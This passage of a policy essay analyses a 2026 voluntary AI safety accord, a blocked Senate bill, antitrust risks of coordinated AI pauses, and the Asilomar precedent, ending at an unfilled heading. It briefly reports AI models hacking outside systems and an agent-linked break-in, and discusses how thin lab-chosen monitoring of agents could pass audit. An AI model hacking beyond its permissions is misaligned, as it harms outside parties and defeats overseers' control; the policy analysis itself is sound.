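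Companies can also revise voluntary rules when they turn out to be wrong. Johnson's task force published its report in December 2024, and less than two years later he called it obsolete. A statute based on the same ideas would still be in force, and companies would be spending money and scarce experts' time on complying with it. Trump made a cruder version of the point when he said that the models are too complex for outsiders to understand easily.

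Trump described the AI race with China as having a winner, a loser and no second place. On this view, a bad American law would waste money and could also give the lead to a government that cares less about the risks Americans worry about. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, says companies need room to innovate in safety and security as well as in capability. A law that required companies to keep using today's methods could therefore make models less safe. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

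The point about bad law is the best of these. Most of the harm in the break-even example comes from a weaker law, and a legislature that acts in a panic can easily write one. But this supports letting an agency update the technical rules, as most of the bills in this debate would, and does not show that nobody should have the power to enforce those rules.

The argument from speed is weaker than it seems. The companies wrote the accord quickly, but it has no deadline, so nobody knows how quickly they will carry it out. Anthropic let in METR's evaluators sixteen days after the signing, but Amodei had promised this more than two weeks before the signing. A company that can quickly strengthen a rule can drop it just as quickly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

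Competition with China is an argument against anything that slows American companies down, including a voluntary agreement that works. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". If so, it has time for the 45 days of testing that the Senate was discussing that morning. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that the same companies already face binding rules and fines in the European Union.

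### Who decides what "robust" means

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord's text mostly supports him. It lists subjects that the controls must cover, which partly limits their scope, but each company decides their scale. The outside evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" by the company. If a lab decided to monitor one in every hundred of its agents' tasks, and the evaluator it hired confirmed that it did, the lab would pass its audit. Someone might object that this isn't the "robust" monitoring the accord calls for, but nobody has the authority to rule on that.

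According to Basu's summary, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Employees had evidently noticed the danger. The accord's fourth layer might have helped, because a board committee could have heard the warnings from someone other than those executives. The committee might still not have acted on them, and no regulator would have known.

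Wheeler's objection is not a rejection of industry standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published in July after AI executives had proposed a common standards-setting framework to the leaders of the G7 democracies, recommended accepting the offer with two changes: government and civil society should join the process, and the results should be enforceable. The September accord made neither change. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Wheeler had put the general principle in five words, "Power does not regulate itself." (Google and Meta, which both signed the accord, are donors to Brookings, so on this subject its funding gives Wheeler no obvious reason to be harsh.)

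Supporters of voluntary rules can answer that journalists, investors and employees can hold a company to a public promise. That's true, and the promise would be more useful if it were specific enough for an outsider to tell when the company had broken it.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill's main terms, as given in Roll Call's report of the debate, differ from the accord's on almost every point that Wheeler raises.

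| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each company | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who examines the model | An evaluator that the company chooses | The board, with access at least 45 days before release |
| Who hears about an incident | The company's own directors | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger |
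| Force | "Morally binding" | Enforceable standards |

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner said the bill was pared down as far as possible and that he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought the Senate could stand still. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether anyone trusted companies on their way to the biggest share offerings in history to put safety ahead of the share price.

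One senator's objection defeated the bill, so the result does not show how the other 99 would have voted. The bill was so new that it did not have a number, and Warner was trying to pass it without a committee vote or a full debate. Senators often make such requests to force an opponent to object in public.

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws. He spoke of an economic and ideological race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". He did not cite the accord in Roll Call's account, and he probably could not have quoted it, because the White House did not release the text until later that day.

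Cruz's record supports the same conclusion. For two years, according to Roll Call, he and the Trump administration had favoured federal preemption of state AI laws and treated competition with China as more important than regulation. The day after he stopped Warner's bill, he blocked one from a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes this as the latest round in a long and bitter rift between the two over AI regulation. The accord concerns hacking and biological weapons, so it can't explain his objection to the deepfake bill, and it isn't needed to explain his objection to Warner's.

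Cruz is open to some AI safety laws, however, and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the bill most likely to lead to action that year, but reported that the two sides disagreed about how far to go. Everett and Gold published their story about the standstill early on 29 September, before anyone had signed anything. Cruz told them that a committee vote would now have to wait for the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress, and that the delay frustrated him.

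### A common cause

The accord did not stop the bill. Cruz would still have objected if the White House meeting had produced no agreement. Senators may have expected a voluntary deal, and that may have made them slightly more relaxed, but the talks over the bill had been going badly for weeks, and the people involved blamed their disagreements with each other.

A better explanation for the coincidence is that the president's opposition to a law led to both the companies' promises and the absence of a law, rather than one leading to the other. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified his opposition as an obstacle two weeks before the accord, and in June Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* had already described agreement in Congress as hard to imagine. A president who opposes regulation but faces a frightened public will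 naturally ask companies for promises instead. His opposition will also make Republican senators less eager to vote for a bill.

Political reluctance may explain both the accord and the delay in Congress, just as it may explain part of Germany's delay over energy taxes. But the accord could still have prolonged that reluctance. Johnson's remarks are weak evidence that it did, because he had shown no sign of wanting a bill even before the accord.

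The accord also does not give Cruz one of the main things he wants from Congress, federal preemption of state laws. Promises signed by six companies cannot override the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only Congress or the courts can do that, so Republicans who care most about preemption still have a reason to negotiate. This is probably the best argument that the accord will delay a federal law less than critics expect.

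### The bill that Anthropic was circulating

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

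The draft looks like a real attempt to find votes, though a cynic could see it as theatre. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) had observed in April that AI companies can propose sweeping ideas that are unlikely to be adopted and still claim to have warned Washington, but a company gets no credit with the public for a bill it circulates in secret. The draft would also let judges decide whether to block a model and would override some state laws, both of which resemble what Cruz had asked for on the Senate floor.

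This supports the critics' case, but not the part about delay. Two and a half weeks after signing the accord, Anthropic was trying to bring about a federal law rather than using the accord as an excuse to wait. But it was also trying to write that law, and the first version was lenient toward companies like Anthropic. In terms of the break-even condition, D looks better than critics feared and q looks worse.

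The override of state laws matters more than the other terms because a weak federal law that cancelled Illinois's audits could leave the public with less protection than if Congress had done nothing. Even a weak law would add a little protection if it left state laws in place. It is unclear how much state law the draft would have cancelled, and Anthropic made the same complaint about its wording.

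Publicity seems to have helped. By the end of November, Amodei's published principles were stricter than the leaked draft on licensing testers, blocking models and overriding state laws. The backlash may not have been the reason, and principles in an essay are easier to write than clauses in a bill. Still, critics could attack the draft before it became law only because somebody leaked it.

### How each side has used the accord

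Opponents of voluntary rules have cited the accord more readily than supporters have, as an example of an inadequate measure. Five days after the signing, in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act. Wheeler's article followed three days later. If critics can use a weak promise to argue for a law, the accord may even help one pass sooner.

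At least one Republican senator, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, saw the accord as a first step. He told reporters that he doubted one meeting could solve the problem, but that Washington should find out which self-imposed rules the industry could accept and perhaps move towards some form of certification. His view matches the supporters' argument that private rules can serve as a first draft of law.

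Sacks had praised the companies for the accord, but when Amodei set out what a law should contain, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). By welcoming the companies' promises but attacking a request to make them binding, Sacks is treating the promises as a substitute for law, whatever the companies meant by them.

### What 2027 could show

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by early December 2026. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner intends to continue, but this Congress ends in early January. Control is due to change then, so Republican leaders will no longer decide alone which bills get a vote. Trump can still veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

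This makes it hard to judge the accord's effect on legislation from what happens in 2027. If no law passes, the veto alone could explain it. If one does pass, the new majority may be the reason, and the accord might still have delayed or weakened it.

If 2027 ends without a binding federal law, that would be only weak evidence that the accord is seriously holding back legislation. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. If they are right, the chance that the year ends without a law is 90%. If they are wrong, the chance is still 75%, because Congress usually fails to pass difficult bills. A year without a law should then raise the 50% only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.375), or about 55%. A binding law would be more informative, lowering it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.125), or about 29%.

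Legislators' actions and statements along the way would be better evidence. It would support the worry if members who now back compulsory testing, such as Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, dropped it and gave the companies' auditors as the reason, or if a committee leader shelved a bill until the accord had "had time to work". Suppose a leader has a 40% chance of doing this if the accord is holding back legislation and a 10% chance if it is not. Seeing it should then raise the probability that the accord is holding back legislation from 50% to 80%. But a leader who never planned to schedule a vote might also cite the accord as an excuse. If the chance of that is 30% rather than 10%, the same remark should raise the probability only to about 57%. The strongest evidence would come from someone who had publicly wanted a vote and then changed their mind.

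It would count against the worry if Congress gave a federal body access to models before release, on terms close to Warner's, or if members of both parties said they voted for a law because of a broken promise or a bad audit under the accord. Such a bill would count against the worry even if the president vetoed it, since Congress would have acted despite the accord.

If Congress passed a law that codified the four layers and overrode the states, companies would still define their own controls, their auditors would still confirm that the controls worked as intended, and Illinois could no longer require more. This result would be the easiest to misread, because anyone checking only whether Congress had acted would count it as a success for the stopgap argument.

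## Competition law and the price of an exemption

The White House accord carries little risk under competition law because none of the companies agreed to wait for another. An agreement that slowed them all down might be a crime. American law treats a deal between rivals to limit or delay supply much as it treats a deal to raise prices, and good motives are usually no defence.

### What section 1 forbids

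Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", or in themselves, and courts will not consider the companies' reasons for making them.

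Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers are illegal per se, and agreements to limit output usually are too. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could count as limiting output, because rivals would be promising each other not to build or launch new models. If a court agreed, the labs would lose without being able to cite the danger as a defense. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

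No court has ever judged a pause in AI development, so the labs could argue for the gentler test. Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist unless rivals cooperated, as in a sports league.

Winning that argument might not protect them from liability, though. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

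Under the rule of reason, courts weigh effects on competition, so a benefit to public safety may not count at all. A lab can argue that common tests benefit competition by helping customers compare models. But the stopgap argument more or less claims that competition itself has become too dangerous, which is much harder to argue under this rule. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. He may be right, but a lab's lawyers can't guarantee that a court would agree.

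### From shared findings to enforced limits

The legal risk depends on what the labs promise each other.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Labs tell each other about flaws and attacks | Rule of reason; low risk if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Labs adopt common safety tests | Rule of reason; more risk if the tests shut out a competitor |
| One lab pauses on its own | No violation, because there is no agreement |
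| Each lab promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any lab's model fails | Uncertain |
| Labs promise each other to pause, with penalties | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

Sharing safety findings is the easiest form of coordination to defend. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a new jailbreak is much the same. The legal position is less clear when a lab reports a worrying ability in an unreleased model, because the lab is also telling its rivals what it will soon be selling.

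Common tests are riskier because companies can use them against a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires in buildings, learned that an American fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had argued that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, which was a real question, but a jury still awarded a manufacturer of plastic conduit $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. Developers of open-weight models could bring a similar case if the large labs wrote a test that no downloadable model could pass.

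A lab that decides on its own to pause breaks no law, even if several labs make the same choice, so Anthropic's 14-day wait is legally safe. But Anthropic has also offered to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. If one of them accepted, the two would have something that looks like a contract.

The scheme for coordinated pausing, in which one lab's failed test stops related work at the others, gets legally riskier as it becomes more binding. In one version, the labs share an auditor and each signs a contract with it, but not with each other. Felstead considers this more defensible, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure still cuts another company's output. He calls the next step "the real quagmire". Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would also use them as evidence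 of an agreement. The legal danger therefore tends to rise with r, the share of risk that coordination removes.

The same problem affects the model interim agreement sketched earlier, under which a joint team tests each new model and the members vote on whether to hold it back. The vote would probably be unlawful because it lets competitors keep a rival's product off the market, though the joint testing could probably continue. The presence of a federal observer would not make the vote lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, even though government officials had known and approved.

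In a lawful version, the labs would pool their test results and then make their own decisions. That would still prevent some honest mistakes, but it would not restrain a lab that races because it fears being overtaken.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent every paying US subscriber to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini.

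The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they rely on this sequence:

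- On 12 September Amodei published his essay, which they treat as the offer. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his view that the government need not take part in talks between labs but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
- Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day, which the plaintiffs treat as acceptance.
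- Two days later, by Stan's account, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.
- The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

No waiver existed, and Congress had passed no exemption. The plaintiffs therefore argue that Amodei's request proves the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's reply proves they went ahead anyway.

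The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether there was an agreement. The four executives never settled on any terms, and a statement like "Dario is right" is weak evidence of a deal. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs in such cases to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and showing that companies acted alike is not enough. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it describes direct contact between rivals, though the labs may have spent those weeks comparing tests, which is probably lawful. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown happened and harmed them, which may be hard because they sued less than a week after the alleged deal.

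Triple damages may be smaller than they sound. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 5% less. They would lose $12 each, or $120 million in total, which the court would triple to $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which could not make the others share it. A frontier lab could afford that. But business customers could bring much larger claims, and if the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the labs' internal messages.

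Company lawyers may already have concluded from the suit that they should keep chief executives quiet. That would be bad for the public, since critics of private coordination reasonably want it done in the open.

The plaintiffs take the danger seriously. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI "could kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements control its safety. Their complaint is close to Karpf's, that private companies have no right to settle this among themselves. They do not object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. The case appears to be still pending, with no news of a ruling by early December 2026.

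### A waiver, guidance or nothing

In September, Amodei requested a waiver for conversations. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Much of what a waiver for conversations would cover is probably already legal, but an exemption for a slowdown would permit the kind of agreement that courts treat most harshly.

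Congress had come close to passing a narrow exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* on 17 September that senators had secured one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued the next day.

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" means that the leading companies want to protect their position. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity for another reason, which was that they wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves. His doubt has some merit, because companies that pause under a legal requirement need no exemption. But the stopgap argument explains why someone might honestly ask for an exemption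 now and regulation later. Ferguson's doubt would be easier to answer if the companies asked for an exemption with an end date.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Two of the harshest critics of an exemption therefore accept a good part of the stopgap argument, that the labs should talk to each other in the meantime. They reject the idea that the labs need special legal protection to do so.

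For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law can handle such agreements but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the major developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

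Antitrust agencies can issue general guidance or reply to a single request. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which states in a "business review letter" whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which one of the Chamber's experts saw as an advantage in a field that changes this quickly. In 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have since opened an inquiry into new ones. Felstead wants the agencies to say in the new guidelines when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

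Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, is also fairly optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance binds only the agency that gives it. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped four subscribers from suing, and it would not stop a state attorney general from doing so. It would reassure labs that want to share findings or build common tests, though a private suit over that work would probably fail anyway. It would do much less for labs that want to enforce a pause.

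Congress has a milder tool than an exemption. Under a 1984 law, later extended to production ventures and standard-setting bodies, courts apply the rule of reason to the cooperation it covers. Participants who notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement can owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. In the invented example, that would cut damages from $360 million to $120 million. A version for AI safety testing would be worth having, though it would still leave a pause open to legal challenge.

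States cannot simply grant the protection themselves. Reason Foundation's *Challenging Government-Sponsored Private Regulation of Competitors* reports that courts are increasingly sceptical when governments let some members of an industry regulate the others. One of its examples is North Carolina's dental board, which tried to drive non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board run by practising dentists could escape federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. California could not protect a pact among labs by approving it without also actively supervising it.

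### What the insurers kept

Congress can require less supervision than that, as it did for insurance in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. In June 1944, the Supreme Court had ruled that the Sherman Act applied to insurance, in a case against an association of nearly 200 fire insurers that had fixed premiums across the South. The ruling alarmed insurers and state officials, and Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act within nine months.

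The act began with a stopgap that suspended the main antitrust laws for insurance until 1948, to give the states time to prepare. After that, the laws would apply to the business of insurance only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law", except that they would apply to boycotts, coercion and intimidation regardless of state regulation. When President Roosevelt signed the act, he said the exemption would cover only what the states were effectively regulating.

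The states passed insurance laws quickly. Congress extended the temporary suspension by six months and let it end in mid-1948, but the exemption remained. In 1958 the Supreme Court accepted that having insurance laws was generally enough for the exemption to apply, without asking how well a state enforced them. Congress did not remove the exemption for health insurance until January 2021, almost 76 years after the act passed, and it still covers most other insurance.

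Insurers had a legitimate reason to want some protection from competition law, because a small insurer has too few customers to estimate risks from its own records and benefits from seeing the whole industry's losses. When Congress ended the exemption for health insurers, it still let them share historical data on losses, and that narrow permission may have been most of what the public needed from the beginning.

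An AI exemption on the same pattern could take effect even with very little regulation in place. If "regulated by state law" were the test, the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois might be enough to exempt a private agreement on which models reach the market.

By the break-even condition, with the earlier example numbers, coordination is worthwhile if the chance of leaving the law weaker is below about 18%, assuming the weakness lasts five years. If it lasted about 76 years, as the health insurers' exemption did, the chance would have to be below 1.2%. That limit is too strict, because nobody should assume that AI risk will stay constant for that long, and an unwanted exemption may do less harm than a bad safety law. But even if the exemption did only a tenth as much harm each month as a bad safety law, the chance would have to be below about 12%.

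### How a section 708 agreement is made

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that helps the government mobilise industry, offers rivals a more limited kind of protection. Companies get it for one agreement at a time, and officials watch them use it. The procedure has six main steps:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence. The act defines this broadly enough to include emergency preparedness and protecting critical infrastructure.
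2. The official consults the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC, and needs the Attorney General's approval before bringing the companies together.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. The agency announces each meeting at least seven days ahead, keeps a full transcript and lets interested outsiders attend unless there are legal grounds for secrecy.
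4. The sponsoring official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and publish that finding.
5. While the companies carry out the agreement, officials oversee their meetings and the antitrust authorities can inspect their records. The Attorney General can change the agreement or end it.
6. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials certify and find the same things again.

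In return, the companies gain a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones like *Buist*. They must prove that they stayed within the agreement, and they lose the defence if their purpose was to break the antitrust laws.

This process was slow during the 2020 pandemic. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) held a public meeting on 21 May to develop an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies, and the agreement took effect on 17 August. The agreement alone allowed the companies to do very little, because they also needed a separate "plan of action" for each kind of product. FEMA published the first plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gloves, in December, almost nine months after the emergency was declared.

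Guidance was much faster. On 4 April, three weeks into the emergency, the Justice Department told several medical distributors in a business review letter that it did not intend to challenge their work with the government to supply hospitals. The agencies had promised to answer pandemic requests within seven days.

The five-year limit forces officials to review an agreement, but they may well decide to renew it. Since the 1990s, the government has repeatedly renewed a section 708 agreement with shipping companies on carrying military cargo. Those renewals may be sensible, because the armed forces still need ships.

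| | Insurance exemption of 1945 | Section 708 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A whole line of business | Actions under one approved agreement |
| Who supervises | States, however lightly | A federal agency, the Attorney General and the FTC |
| When it ends | When Congress repeals it | After five years, unless officials renew it |
| Who must act to keep it | Nobody | The sponsoring official and the Attorney General |

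### Using section 708 for AI

Thomas has proposed starting an AI version of FINRA through a section 708 agreement. The Commerce Department would be the natural sponsor, since it has powers under the act and houses CAISI, the government's AI testing office. After the Hugging Face break-in, an official could plausibly find that AI agents threaten critical infrastructure.

It is less clear whether the law covers an agreement to slow down. The section's title refers to preparedness and to expanding production and supply. The pandemic agreement was meant to get more masks to hospitals, whereas a pause would mean fewer models. The text granting the power is broader than the title, so a court might accept a pause as a defence measure, but a lab's lawyers would want that settled before relying on it. Labs could start with joint testing, which looks more like ordinary preparedness.

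The two-stage design used in the pandemic would suit AI. A general agreement could set out membership, secrecy and the role of officials. One plan of action could then cover shared tests, and another could set a delay for models that fail them. Before approving the delay, the Attorney General would have to find that shared tests alone were not enough. This requirement is useful because it makes the companies justify each extra restriction on competition.

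Section 708 would need some additions for this purpose. The agreement should expire in much less than five years, because frontier AI in 2031 may have little in common with the models of 2026. It should bar any discussion of prices, customers or ordinary products. Smaller developers need a way to object to a test that excludes them, and the public should see a summary of any meeting that officials close for security reasons. The sponsor would need enough experts to notice when the companies are drafting the rules for their own benefit.

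Federal supervision also has to reduce the risk of a weaker law enough to justify the delay it causes. In the break-even example, coordination has 24 months to do some good before the law would have come. If the paperwork took nine of those months, as it did for masks, the gain would fall from 4.8 units to 3. A 10% chance of a weaker law would then be enough to make the bargain a bad one, since the total loss is 3.3 units. If supervision cut that chance to 5%, the loss would fall to 2.4 units and the bargain would be worthwhile again.

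The defence would also apply only in American courts. The European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and a pause would affect customers there too, so the labs would need to satisfy the European Commission separately.

A bigger obstacle is that the Attorney General has to approve the agreement, so the procedure cannot help labs whose government does not want them to slow down. It could help where a government wants labs to coordinate until it has enough experts to write safety rules. On 29 September, the White House gathered the heads of the leading companies and asked them for a "morally binding" promise. The administration could have begun a section 708 agreement with them then, but within weeks it was dismissing their request for an exemption as an attempt to shield themselves from competition.

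## Whether private arrangements can be unwound

Critics of the stopgap argument expect private rules on AI to be as hard to remove as health insurers' antitrust exemption, which lasted almost 76 years. The history of several other industries supports them. A famous case that seems to contradict them began in 1974, when biologists stopped some of their own experiments. Within two years, the US government had issued rules for the work.

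### How temporary arrangements become permanent

A temporary arrangement can start to become entrenched, or hard to remove after the reason for it has gone, when a law refers to a private standard. Using a private standard saves a government without technical staff a great deal of work. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, describes how American cities adopted standards from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation that grew out of work fire insurers began funding in 1895. Fires had destroyed large parts of several cities, but developers and residents who wanted cheap buildings opposed strict rules, and city governments lacked the expertise to write good ones. UL tested building materials and electrical devices, and local governments wrote its standards into their building codes. A city that later wants to drop such a standard has to amend its code and find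 a replacement.

Expertise also builds up in whichever organisation does the work. UL's founder and his small staff ran 75 tests in 1895, and by the late 1920s UL had more than 200 engineers and 250 inspectors. A 1922 article in UL's magazine defended its claim to a monopoly because nobody else was equally competent, but cities were unlikely to become competent while UL did the testing. Lytton considers UL reliable, so a private body can become permanent by doing its job well.

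Companies' spending on compliance has a similar effect. Once a company has built laboratories and trained staff to meet one set of rules, switching to a better set costs it money. It may also like the old rules because newcomers have to pay to meet them too.

Private practice also gives later rules a baseline. A legislator who proposes what the leading companies already do can say that the bill will cost them almost nothing, while one who proposes more has to justify the additional requirements.

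### The recombinant DNA moratorium

On 18 July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. The first kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

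Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) reports that Berg's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Time's *Doomsday* later described the moratorium as "only a stopgap". Every scientist in the field observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

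About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, then approved a provisional statement of those safeguards, with four or five people against. One of the opponents, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had worried earlier in the week about draft recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

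The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976, according to testimony to California legislators by Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers (Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*). Some accounts say July, when the government published them in its official journal. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months, and the government took 23 months from the first appeal to produce its own rules.

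This is the best precedent for the stopgap argument, but the government's rules were not law. They bound laboratories that took NIH money, which included the great majority of those working with recombinant DNA, but not private companies. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies agreed that new legislation was needed, and Congress considered several bills. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard lobbied for a clause letting federal standards override local ones, and withdrew its support from one bill when an amendment softened the wording. The chairman of a House committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill.

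Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a compromise that would have extended the NIH safety requirements to all public and private work for two years. This statutory stopgap did not pass either. *Pathogen Security*, a later article on laboratory rules, credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early. If so, Asilomar forestalled legislation as well as leading to a quick handover. The lack of a law seems to have done little harm because the dangers scientists feared never appeared, but nobody could have known that in 1974.

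The safety rules also lasted much longer than the pause. Scientists at a 1977 conference concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, but the NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978. Here entrenchment made the rules too strict for a while, rather than too weak. Biologists still use the NIH guidelines as a safety benchmark, according to *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies*.

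*Scientific slop*, a critique of self-governance in science, argues that Asilomar failed in substance because competitive pressure led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. The National Library of Medicine says instead that scientists dropped them because experience showed the dangers to be minimal. The later safety record supports the library's explanation, though competition probably made scientists more eager to accept the evidence. AI labs that relaxed a joint rule would also say they had learned it was unnecessary, and outsiders would need the labs' test results to check that claim.

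### Why Biogen wanted rules

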